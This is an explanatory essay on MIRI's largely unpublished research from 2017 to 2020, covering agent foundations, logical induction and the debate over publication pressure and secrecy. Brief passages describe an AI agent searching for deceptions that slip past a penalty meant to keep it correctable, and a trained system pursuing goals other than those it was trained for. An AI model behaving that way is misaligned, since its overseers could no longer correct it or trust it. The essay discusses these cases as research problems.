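# MIRI's unpublished research, 2017 to 2020, as a test of freedom from publication pressure

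## MIRI's early research and the complaint about publication pressure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. From 2013 to 2017 its researchers worked mostly in the open. In 2017 they began new projects that they kept largely private. MIRI made privacy the default for its results in 2018, and in December 2020 it announced that the new projects had largely failed. Some researchers in the field believe that the need to publish keeps scientists away from hard problems. MIRI's staff worked for about three years with very little need to publish, so their experience is a rough test of this claim, based on a single case.

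Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would come with greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he examined it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012, its staff worked mainly on building communities of people concerned with threats to human survival. In 2013 the institute took its current name and made mathematical research its main work.

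The problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend is now usually called alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper from outside MIRI, describes the problem as how to create agents, or systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, that behave as the user intends. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein set a stricter standard. They call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they want a formal account of why anyone should be confident that it does.

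They think testing alone will not supply that confidence. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) to make an oscillator. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, and a system smarter than its designers could find far stranger ones.

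MIRI responded with agent foundations, mostly mathematical research on how an agent that is part of its world can reason, decide and trust its successors. MIRI wanted an idealized description of general intelligence, and Soares and Fallenstein explain why with the example of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible continuations and backtracks. Nobody can build the full tree, but from Shannon's description engineers knew exactly what problem a chess program has to solve, and they could ask why a practical shortcut should be expected to work.

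In November 2018, Nate Soares of MIRI called this kind of work "deconfusion", meaning reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as, he wrote, were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty, without Georg Cantor's talent, he had cleared up the confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Once someone has achieved deconfusion, it passes easily to other people. Until then, researchers have little to show for their work, which makes publication a problem.

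### The 2014 agenda

MIRI set out its program in December 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the paper by Soares and Fallenstein, then titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", and six supporting papers. The agenda has three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, how to state beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that early versions will contain mistakes.

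Most of the open problems concerned reliability, and they arose because the standard formal models put the agent outside its environment, like a player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, and it may encounter copies of itself or build its own replacement.

Suppose an agent's goal is to maximize the amount of diamond, which its designers have defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent starts to model the world using quantum physics, it has to work out what counts as an atom in the new model, and no general method exists for doing so. Another example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can be certain that the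 copy will make the same move, so it does better by cooperating. Standard causal reasoning still recommends betrayal because it treats the copy's move as fixed.

A different difficulty arises when an agent designs a smarter successor. The agent cannot predict everything the successor will do, since otherwise the successor would not be smarter. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor's reasoning, being similar, is sound too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof cannot establish that another agent of the same kind reasons soundly. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

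By the time of the agenda, MIRI had one clean positive result. Bárász and colleagues had built a model, with working code, in which agents read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of these agents cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and still cannot be exploited. MIRI also had partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle in toy models. Its attempts at corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction or shutdown by its makers, had mostly failed. For example, a penalty for deceiving the programmers leaves the agent with a reason to look for deceptions that the definition misses. Soares later also counted several new decision theories, built partly to handle copies of an agent and predictors of its behavior, among the institute's main achievements.

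In choosing these problems, Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that were tractable, uncrowded, useful for alignment in particular, and unsafe to hand over to AI systems. By "tractable" they meant concrete enough to allow immediate progress. MIRI therefore favored problems that it could start on at once and that almost no one else was working on, rather than simply the hardest ones available.

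In July 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, closer to machine learning, and planned to split its time about evenly between the two. The new agenda had eight topics, including how to train a system to notice when its data leave a question open and how to make it pursue a goal with few side effects. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) also compared its approach with "Concrete problems in AI safety", an agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. Agent foundations began with the least understood problems because MIRI thought they would probably need the most work and were most likely to change the overall picture. The Google Brain agenda began with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems because those were the easiest to connect to existing AI research. Neither rationale involves careers, and Amodei and Olah's group had a good reason for its choice, since it expected practical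 work to be useful across many kinds of risk. Still, a researcher who needs to publish will be much more comfortable starting where a literature and its reviewers already exist.

### Logical induction

The July 2016 announcement also promised a major breakthrough on logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning well about consequences one has not had time to work out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published it that September in *Logical Induction*.

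Probability theory handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed, but not ignorance about the consequences of what one already knows. For example, a computer can check whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but suppose nobody has run the calculation. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since in logic a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). A perfect probabilistic reasoner would then have to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, and this requirement doesn't help a reasoner with limited time.

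Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for each share every day, and traders may buy and sell at those prices. A price of 50 cents on day n means a probability of one half, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.5. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover produces proofs one after another. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trader with finite risk tolerance can make unlimited profits with a strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

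Suppose the reasoner prices each claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for digits too far out to calculate in time. A trader sells one share of every such claim. About one in ten will pay out $1, so the trader collects 30 cents a share and pays out 10 on average. After a thousand digits the profit is around $200, and it keeps growing, so a reasoner that keeps the price at 30 cents breaks the criterion. If the price is 3 cents, a trader who buys makes 7 cents a share on average. If there is no efficient way to guess the digits, only prices close to 10 cents satisfy the criterion, which matches the sensible probability of one in ten. When the theorem prover settles a digit, the price of that claim moves to $1 or $0.

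The reasoner learns consistency through the same device. Take two claims about a program, that it outputs 0 when given the input 7 and that it outputs 1 when given the same input. At most one can be true. If the reasoner priced each at 60 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and owe at most $1, gaining at least 20 cents every day the mistake lasted. So the reasoner has to learn that the two prices may add up to no more than $1, and it can learn this before anyone has run the program.

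The researchers proved that a computable algorithm meets the criterion, and that many other desirable properties follow from it. One is that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which bears on the worry about successors. The researchers called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power, it does not decide what is worth thinking about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Soares did not expect machine learning engineers to use it. He was pleased that there was now a theory of how, in principle, to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could have written down a few years earlier.

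Logical induction is evidence that researchers can publish and still do deep work. The problem it addresses goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1950. Five MIRI researchers made real progress on it and released the result with full proofs, at a time when the institute still worked in the open. This doesn't show that openness is harmless to people in other positions, because MIRI was funded by donations and none of the five needed a tenure committee's approval to stay there.

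### The complaint

Publication pressure is the pressure on researchers to choose problems and methods that will produce publishable, easily judged results, which they need for jobs, funding or standing. The complaint is that it steers alignment researchers toward easy problems, supposedly through several steps.

The complaint starts with short appointments. A doctoral student, postdoctoral researcher or grant holder has a few years at most before somebody decides whether to keep paying. The people who decide cannot follow every topic closely, so they rely on what they can judge quickly, such as accepted papers, clean theorems and better benchmark scores. This puts people who work on hard problems at a disadvantage, because their work may produce no results for years and quite often never produces any.

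Suppose, for illustration, that a routine problem yields a paper in any given year with probability 0.8, while a hard one yields nothing for five years and then, with probability 0.2, something important. At a review after two years, the researcher with the routine problem has at least one paper with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The researcher with the hard problem has none, and so has the same publication record as someone who has done no work. Even if nobody is cynical, those who chose routine problems keep their posts, train the next students and review the next papers. After a few rounds, the field's idea of a good problem has shifted toward problems that can be finished in time for a review.

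Soares described a further handicap of deconfusion research in a 2018 footnote. His main discomfort with academic papers was that he knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could report that "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". The new statement usually sounds obvious once made, so it does not look like an impressive practical result. He added that all the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining what had originally confused him. This is first-hand evidence that aiming at academic publication distorted how he wrote up his results, but he does not say that it changed which problems he worked on.

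Yudkowsky did make the stronger charge, against the whole field, in 2022. He argued that nearly everyone in AI safety had come to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. As long as this brought in funding, he thought, they had little reason to try something harder and more unpleasant that would probably fail. He also thought the field had no way to recognize real progress, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. In 2024 MIRI made the same criticism more mildly, describing other researchers as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties".

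All of these statements come from one institute, and researchers whose work reviewers do not reward would be inclined to complain that reviewers favor the wrong work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in an online publication about AI, provides a little outside support. It quotes a former OpenAI employee on the company's practice of vetting papers before release. If staff expected that a project would not get clearance, he said, they would wonder, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" Researchers there dropped work because they could not publish it, so the prospect of publication partly determined what they worked on, as the complaint describes. But this evidence comes from one anonymous witness, and the filter in his case was the company's concern for its image rather than academic review.

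### The case for publication

The opposing argument is that publication is how researchers find out that they are wrong. In MIRI's own field, for example, Hutter and colleagues defined a way of assigning starting probabilities to logical sentences in 2013, with attractive properties. That same year, Sawin and Demski proved that no computation could even approximate it. Three years later, Garrabrant and colleagues listed computability first among their requirements and named the 2013 proposal as one that this requirement excludes. A group that had not published the proposal might have kept building on it for a long time.

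An article in Transformer argues that AI safety has lost something by moving out of the universities. It says that in a small community where researchers, funders and friends overlap, ideas do not get enough scrutiny, and a few can come to dominate. The article reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, rediscover existing methods because they ignore academic venues. It also cites a group of researchers who compare current claims about scheming AI systems with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists who badly wanted a result tended to see it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a large donor in the community the article criticizes, so the criticism does not favor the funder.

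The article also describes problems with peer review. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, and overworked reviewers in computer science have ChatGPT do their reviews often enough that a major conference has condemned the practice. Many alignment researchers instead post preprints or write on public forums, where they get criticism much sooner. Their work skips formal review but still has readers, who may matter more than referees for catching mistakes.

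David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding the usual publication venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. None of the reasons was that writing a paper would have forced them onto an easier problem. Krueger reported these reasons informally in 2023, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that convenience explains some of the decisions not to publish that people attribute to principle.

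The disagreement is over how someone working on a very hard problem learns of an error. In much of machine learning, experiments reveal errors. Deconfusion work has few experiments, and a wrong concept can feel like an insight for years. Outside critics would then be most valuable in the kind of research that journals and conferences are worst at rewarding. Yudkowsky says the field cannot recognize progress and takes this as a reason to distrust reviewers, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a small group that judges its own work. Soares himself listed the loss of feedback from outside scientists among the drawbacks of keeping research private.

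### Three freedoms

People who speak of escaping publication pressure often run together three conditions that can occur separately.

The complaint is only about the duty to publish. Without that duty, no employer or funder would count papers, and researchers would write when they had something to report. They could still be completely open. An independent researcher who posts an argument on a public forum once a year has no such duty and still gets criticism.

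Secrecy means keeping results inside the group. It has its own rationale, the fear that a finding will help capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. MIRI had this fear before 2017. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as recalling that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Secrecy does not by itself relieve pressure. The OpenAI staff whose papers went through company vetting worked under considerable secrecy, and were less free to choose their projects as a result.

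Last, a group may lack outside evaluation, meaning that no competent outsider ever judges its work. Secrecy makes this likely, but publishing papers that nobody understands has much the same effect. Soares wrote that he kept meeting deep misunderstandings among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to infer the motives behind them. By that account, MIRI was getting little useful evaluation even while it published. A secretive group can still get outside evaluation by showing its work to a few people who promise to keep it confidential.

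MIRI's 2018 policy combined secrecy with freedom from any duty to publish, and it also removed much of the outside evaluation. If a group working this way does badly, that does not necessarily refute the complaint about publication pressure, because secrecy or a lack of critics may have caused the poor results.

If the complaint is right, a group that escapes the pressure should move toward problems that others avoid, including ones with no result in sight, and keep working on them through years without results. Across many such groups, attempts on hard problems should succeed more often than they do in universities. This last prediction is weak for any single group, because most attempts on a hard problem fail no matter who makes them. If the case for publication is right, a group without outside readers will hold on to bad ideas for longer, discover its errors late, and have trouble convincing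 anyone of what it has learned.

Removing publication pressure should change a group's research more if the pressure was strong to begin with. At MIRI it was weak: donors paid the salaries, the 2014 agenda already started from the problems its researchers understood least, and that agenda had led to a published result, logical induction. A university group freed from publication pressure would have changed much more.

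## The 2018 decision and its reasons

On 22 November 2018, MIRI posted "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions". Nate Soares, the executive director, signed it and noted in a footnote that other staff had written parts of it. He described the research MIRI had begun in 2017, explained why the institute would share less of its work, and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. Bensinger (2018) linked to the update the same day in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI.

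Soares described the research only in outline. The staff were writing software to test their intuitions about alignment, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Their most ambitious aim was a new foundation for optimization, the automated search for better solutions to a problem. Most modern machine learning relies on gradient descent, which improves a system through many small adjustments to its internal numbers and tends to produce systems that are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly applicable but transparent from the start. It did not have to be as fast as gradient descent, and Soares warned that it would not be able to classify images, such as cat pictures, "anytime soon".

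Under the new rule, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. This reversed the usual practice in computer science, where researchers publish unless they have a reason not to. The rule allowed exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI, he announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that the institute had agreed to let his research stay public by default. A commenter on the post, who defended the policy, wrote that if everyone in a research program thought the work should obviously be public, then it should be, without any bureaucracy.

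### Haste and the cost of explaining

Soares believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, was likely to cause a catastrophe, especially if its makers relied on brute force and could not interpret what they had built. He did not know how soon AGI would arrive, but the speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of his colleagues. He also thought that deconfusion, or clearing up basic concepts, probably had to happen in sequence, because some confusions cannot be resolved until others have been. If so, any time a key researcher spends on other work delays every later step, and writing for outsiders takes a lot of time.

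Soares did not think outsiders got much in return. He compared MIRI's work with the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects by intuition and could pass on what he knew only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those pages into a few equations. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations, and Soares thought other AI researchers could likewise wait until MIRI had something equally compact. If the rest of the world had been as confused and worried as MIRI was, he wrote, withholding the work would have felt like a much greater loss. But he said most people looked at MIRI's staff "kind of funny" when the staff got excited about logical induction.

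Soares's comparison to Faraday and Maxwell also supports the opposite policy of sharing unfinished ideas. As Soares tells it, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Maxwell did not work for Faraday, and he could help only because Faraday had shared ideas that he could not yet express properly. If MIRI kept its notebooks private, only its own staff could develop its ideas in this way.

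MIRI had also stopped trying to win people over. Soares thought outreach already made up a large majority of the research effort inspired by concern about AGI. Many people worked only on outreach, and many others chose their technical problems partly to strengthen the field and attract newcomers. He named Paul Christiano of OpenAI among those working directly on the core problems, and he wanted more of that work. He believed it was usually small communities that cleared up deep confusions, and that the results spread quickly once the concepts made sense. He therefore thought MIRI lost little by neglecting the wider field in the meantime.

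### Two kinds of insight

A finding that helps people align AI might also help them build more powerful AI, and Soares used two pieces of mathematics to explain why MIRI could not easily tell when this would happen. One is interval arithmetic, which keeps track of errors in computer calculations. Suppose a program needs the square root of a measured quantity between 1.99 and 2.01. An ordinary program takes the single value 2 and returns 1.41421, with no indication of the possible error. A program using interval arithmetic takes both bounds and returns two bounds on the true root, about 1.410 and 1.418. The method took careful thought to work out, but it makes calculations no faster, and people use it only for the guarantee. Discovering it carried no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which machine learning depends.

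Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. Yet probability theory alone cannot recognize a cat in a picture, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who first studied games of dice had no way of knowing that their work would lead to machine learning.

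Soares wanted to distribute MIRI's findings as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, so that AI developers would adopt them. But if they resembled probability theory, publishing them could bring dangerous AI closer. He thought it was very hard to know in advance which one a finding resembled, because the ideas that follow from it may take five or ten years to appear.

Suppose that publishing a harmless finding does one unit of good and publishing a dangerous one does 20 units of harm. Publication is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Nobody with a new concept can reliably tell a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent risk. But a group that waits can still publish later, and publication can't be undone. Soares wanted to keep this option open, for a very long time if necessary. Meanwhile MIRI could decide which findings to develop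 and whether to show them to everyone, to other closed research groups, or only to organizations that it considered careful. He admitted that the longer MIRI held back a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely it was that someone else would spend months rediscovering it.

The strength of this argument depends on how AGI is developed. A LessWrong commenter called rk described the belief behind it, which is that intelligence may require many fundamental insights and safety may require similar ones, so work on safety may also help build AGI. If developers can instead reach AGI by extending existing methods, research on aligning those methods reveals fewer insights that would help them build it. Soares accepted part of this. If deep learning was already close to AGI, he wrote, MIRI's theories would probably come too late to influence capabilities research, so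 publishing them would do less harm. But MIRI would also have the greatest need to hurry in that case, whereas the fear of dangerous insights applies most strongly if AGI is far away. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

The fear of dangerous insights also depends on the research succeeding. Soares thought MIRI should plan for success because most of its expected impact lay in futures where the research succeeded. But if the research failed, MIRI would have accepted the drawbacks of secrecy to protect very little.

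### Closed rooms

According to Soares, the same fear was already slowing the research. MIRI researchers knew that a new idea might someday help capabilities research. Checking whether it would was tiring, and most had not done it, so they tended to avoid such ideas before they were fully formed. Soares thought they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, possibly including most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for. Researchers who work in public in effect limit themselves to ideas that are safe to share with everybody, which excludes many that are only probably safe.

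Until the policy, MIRI's researchers had worried about whether an idea was dangerous before telling even their colleagues. The policy let them discuss an idea among themselves and consider the danger only if they wanted to release it. Soares thought this helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

MIRI had tried this on a small scale, at closed retreats and in closed rooms. Everyone there knew that nobody would pass on what they heard, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. The researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely.

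He gave no figures and did not compare closed retreats with open ones. A retreat also takes people away from email and meetings, which could explain part of the effect. People may feel freer because nobody in the room is likely to object, and that can produce worse ideas as well as better ones. Still, the account is plausible. Davidmanheim, a commenter on Bensinger's LessWrong page, wrote that people in biosecurity have a similar problem. They avoid discussing in public how to prevent certain threats, because the discussion could prompt bad actors to look into them.

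Davidmanheim thought the real burden was having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses. MIRI's policy removed this separation among colleagues but introduced one between staff and everyone else. A commenter from the LessWrong offices made this point under Hubinger's post, quoting their own advice to a friend about accepting secrets. The commenter said that people who accept the wrong secret find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, because they might let something slip, and cannot tell others the true reasons for their beliefs. The commenter gave MIRI as an example.

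MIRI could have chosen a milder policy, such as keeping its brainstorming private and publishing by default once an idea was ready, but that might not have been enough. Soares found that people realized how much attention they gave to their audience only after a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nobody would share the conversation "at all anytime soon". Researchers who expect to publish in a few months may never get that relief from thinking about an audience.

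### How much of this was about publication pressure

Parts of the post do sound like the complaint about publication pressure. Soares expected insights to come faster if the staff did not feel "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". He wanted them to follow the research directions they found most compelling and stop worrying about whether their ideas were persuasive or easy to defend. He complained that no venue in AI would take a deconfusion result. He also told job applicants they would enjoy doing research without having to write grant proposals.

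Yet he ranked this relief low among his reasons. He wrote that freeing the researchers' attention might add some speed, but that MIRI did not consider it "a major consideration on its own". His evidence for the benefit was also fairly thin. He observed that many startup founders like to work in secret at first, and that scientists have often done early-stage work alone or in remote places, perhaps because they could develop a new way of seeing a problem without constantly translating it into other people's terms. But people mostly remember the isolated scientists who succeeded.

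Ben Pace, another commenter on Bensinger's page, took the point about focus more seriously than Soares had. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked in isolation from 1945 to 1948 and thought this gave him a confidence in his own work that did not depend on consensus or fashion. Grothendieck later met contemporaries who seemed to him more gifted, but they did beautiful work within a framework that others had set and never broke out of it. This is closer to the complaint about publication pressure than anything Soares wrote, because it concerns which problems people choose. But Grothendieck describes three years alone followed by a career among other mathematicians, which is a reason to allow researchers a period of solitude but gives little support to a standing rule of secrecy.

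According to Soares, MIRI's researchers were avoiding ideas that might help capabilities research, out of conscience. He did not say that they had been avoiding hard problems for the sake of their careers. Complete job security would not have stopped them from avoiding these ideas, and a professor who didn't worry about helping capabilities research would never have avoided them.

Others have described the policy's purpose similarly. Years later, a MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* wrote that the institute had adopted closed-by-default research for fear of accelerating progress toward superintelligence. The commenter who defended the policy under Hubinger's post did mention pressure, writing that social incentives in machine learning favor publishing, so many people will conclude without enough evidence that a result is obviously safe. The commenter said the policy was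 there to "remove undue pressures to make publication decisions prematurely". This pressure affects what researchers do with a result they already have, whereas the complaint is about which problems they choose.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
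- It would do less to speed up researchers elsewhere, who would no longer get its insights as they arose.
- Visitors, remote scholars and outside scientists would give it less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and have social costs.

He expected these costs to be substantial, and wrote that they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. But by 2018, outreach seemed less like MIRI's particular strength than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers and people worried about AI discussed the risks. MIRI also had more money. Clark (2018) explained in *Google obtains new ImageNet state-of-the-art with GPipe*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that the institute had received millions of dollars in 2017 from people who had profited from the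 rise of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. With further funding since then, it could plan for the long term.

MIRI's funding is the best evidence that it had been under some publication pressure. The concern that donors might stop paying for work they could not see had helped keep MIRI from closing its research sooner. This pressure fell on the institute as a whole rather than on individual researchers competing for posts. New funding eased the pressure but did not remove it, and MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced both the nondisclosure policy and the opening of the year's fundraiser, timed around Giving Tuesday.

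MIRI had a plan for only one of the five drawbacks, the difficulty of recruiting. Soares invited programmers to four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk. MIRI also ran summer programs, which had taken six interns and 30 fellows that year. Soares thought it was easier to see where to go next in the new research than in agent foundations, so recruits no longer needed to share the staff's research taste so closely. He was not very worried about the loss to researchers elsewhere, although he admitted it was a real loss for the few outsiders working on the same problems. He wrote that MIRI would probably have to accept the remaining drawbacks in full, including the loss of feedback.

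Soares offered recruits another kind of feedback, through questions such as "did my code type-check?" and "do we have a proof?" A type check confirms that the parts of a program fit together, and a proof confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Both catch real mistakes, but neither shows whether the concepts are the right ones for alignment. The loss of outside critics was more serious because, as Soares wrote, people had to judge the progress for the moment mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

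### Predictions

Soares expected the policy to produce a "significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. He reported that letting researchers have their insights first and decide about publication later had already helped. But he did not say how to measure the gain, and nobody can rerun the same program in the open to compare. The program's eventual failure doesn't settle the question either, because faster work would also have led to a dead end sooner.

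Soares's prediction about the future of the research itself was easier to check. "None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote, and some of the staff hoped that it would open ways to attack all the basic problems of aligning AI systems that perform limited tasks. About two years later, MIRI announced that the program had largely failed. Soares had based his confidence on how the work was developing. When Benya Fallenstein began its predecessor around 2015, nobody knew whether her intuitions would work out, and since then the research had kept opening exciting new lines of inquiry. But failing research can also keep opening new lines of inquiry, because each failure gives researchers something else to try.

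Soares also reported that, while working mainly on the new research, he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the 2014 agenda's question about trust in successors. He wrote that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not putting much time into papers. He had already decided to publish, so the delay reflected his preference for spending time on research rather than any concern about danger.

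### First reactions

Most of the early commenters on Bensinger's page were sympathetic. Pace thought closed-by-default research was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field, but he found the decision sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson pointed out that Soares had left out people who were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years, he argued, would want to read its work now to find out whether they could do it and to start thinking along the right lines. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through them anyway.

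A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims and effects, and did not want to spend it duplicating what MIRI had already found out about some new form of optimization. Another commenter, John_Maxwell, thought separate teams of AI safety researchers could catch each other's fatal flaws. He cited an account of NASA giving the same specification to three independent teams and letting their programs vote, since the three were unlikely to share a bug. The safety teams would eventually have to compare their results, though, and MIRI's new policy made that harder.

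John_Maxwell also criticized MIRI's use of "optimization", one of its central concepts. In machine learning, he wrote, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI used it in this sense but also for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and he thought the two had little in common. Charlie Steiner doubted that a replacement for gradient descent would be much easier to understand, because any program that can recognize cats has to be complicated. Both were questioning the foundations of research they had seen only in a short public outline, and nobody from MIRI replied in the thread.

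Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organization to stop openly publishing all its findings, and its decision as the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, was more welcoming. He wrote in his newsletter that many AI researchers were privately considering when to keep research to themselves, and he quoted OpenAI's April 2018 charter, in which the company predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. But OpenAI also expected sharing safety research to become more important, and safety research was what MIRI had decided to keep private. Clark told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. Because the research was hidden, most of that data would have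 to come from MIRI's own staff.

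## How the unpublished program was run, 2017 to 2020

The unpublished program was well under way before MIRI announced its policy on secrecy. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that MIRI planned to spend the year on new directions in safety research, and that Soares was handing staff management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, to make time for his own research. *2017 in Review* (2018) described 2017 as a transitional year because MIRI's new projects relied much more on programming and experiments than its earlier mathematical work had.

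The projects grew out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from a few paragraphs that Soares wrote in November 2018 and from short remarks in later reports to donors. He wrote that the projects aimed to find a new foundation for optimization, identify parts of cognition that could be made transparent, and run experiments on particular alignment problems.

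### What the researchers were trying to build

The new foundation would have been an alternative to gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a system's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. Suppose a system has a single number w and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope of the error is 2(w − 3) = −6, so the error falls as w rises. With a step of one tenth of the slope, w moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, getting closer to 3 each time. Large modern networks have billions of such numbers that nobody sets by hand, and nobody knows what most of them do.

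Soares worried that this kind of search can produce a system whose goals differ from the search's target. His example was evolution, which favored genes that spread but produced people who enjoy ice cream and video games and use birth control, none of which helps spread their genes. Similarly, a large network trained to pursue one goal may end up pursuing another that was merely correlated with it during training.

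In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) predicted that most kinds of AGI would need years of further work before anyone could align them. It wanted developers to start from designs they understood well enough to say which problem each part solves and why the parts work together safely, much as the makers of secure software can explain simply why their program has no unforeseen weaknesses. Nobody can yet explain a large network trained by gradient descent in this way.

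The same wish explains the interest in transparent cognition. Early AI programs, which researchers now call "good old-fashioned AI", followed rules that people wrote by hand. A medical program might contain the rule that a fever and a certain rash suggest measles. Anyone can read such a rule, but the program fails when a patient does not fit the rules. A neural network handles unfamiliar cases better, but its knowledge is spread over numbers that mean nothing individually. Soares wanted parts of cognition that people could follow as cognition, without returning to old-fashioned AI or giving up all connection to how networks process information. He did not give an example of such a part.

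Soares said even less about the experiments. They involved alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had previously put into a computer environment, but he did not name the problems. The best clue is a question he used to attract job applicants, whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Such a limit would matter if a system could start a powerful search of its own while working on a modest task. Soares said only that the work might shed light on the question if it succeeded, so MIRI may never have tested it.

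All the projects used abstract theory to keep the researchers' thinking about their software coherent, so they wrote much of it in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a number or a list of names. A compiler, the program that prepares code to run, can use types to reject code that tries to add a number to a list. Some languages have dependent types, which can also refer to particular values. With these, a programmer can declare that a function takes a list of n items and returns a list of n + 1 items, and the function will compile only if this holds for every n. A program that compiles therefore comes with proofs of whatever its types specify. MIRI (2019) told prospective applicants that experience with dependent types was useful for its work.

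This is a sensible way to build software whose behavior people can reason about, but someone first has to express the desired property as a type. Nobody knows how to do that for a property like "pursues the goals its developers intend".

MIRI has never published the program's algorithms, code or experimental results, or said which alignment problems it studied. When MIRI announced that the program had largely failed, it described the aim in one sentence and did not say at what point the approach failed. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), the program was the institute's largest focus, but MIRI also ran many other projects, most of which were nondisclosed-by-default too.

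### Hiring and spending

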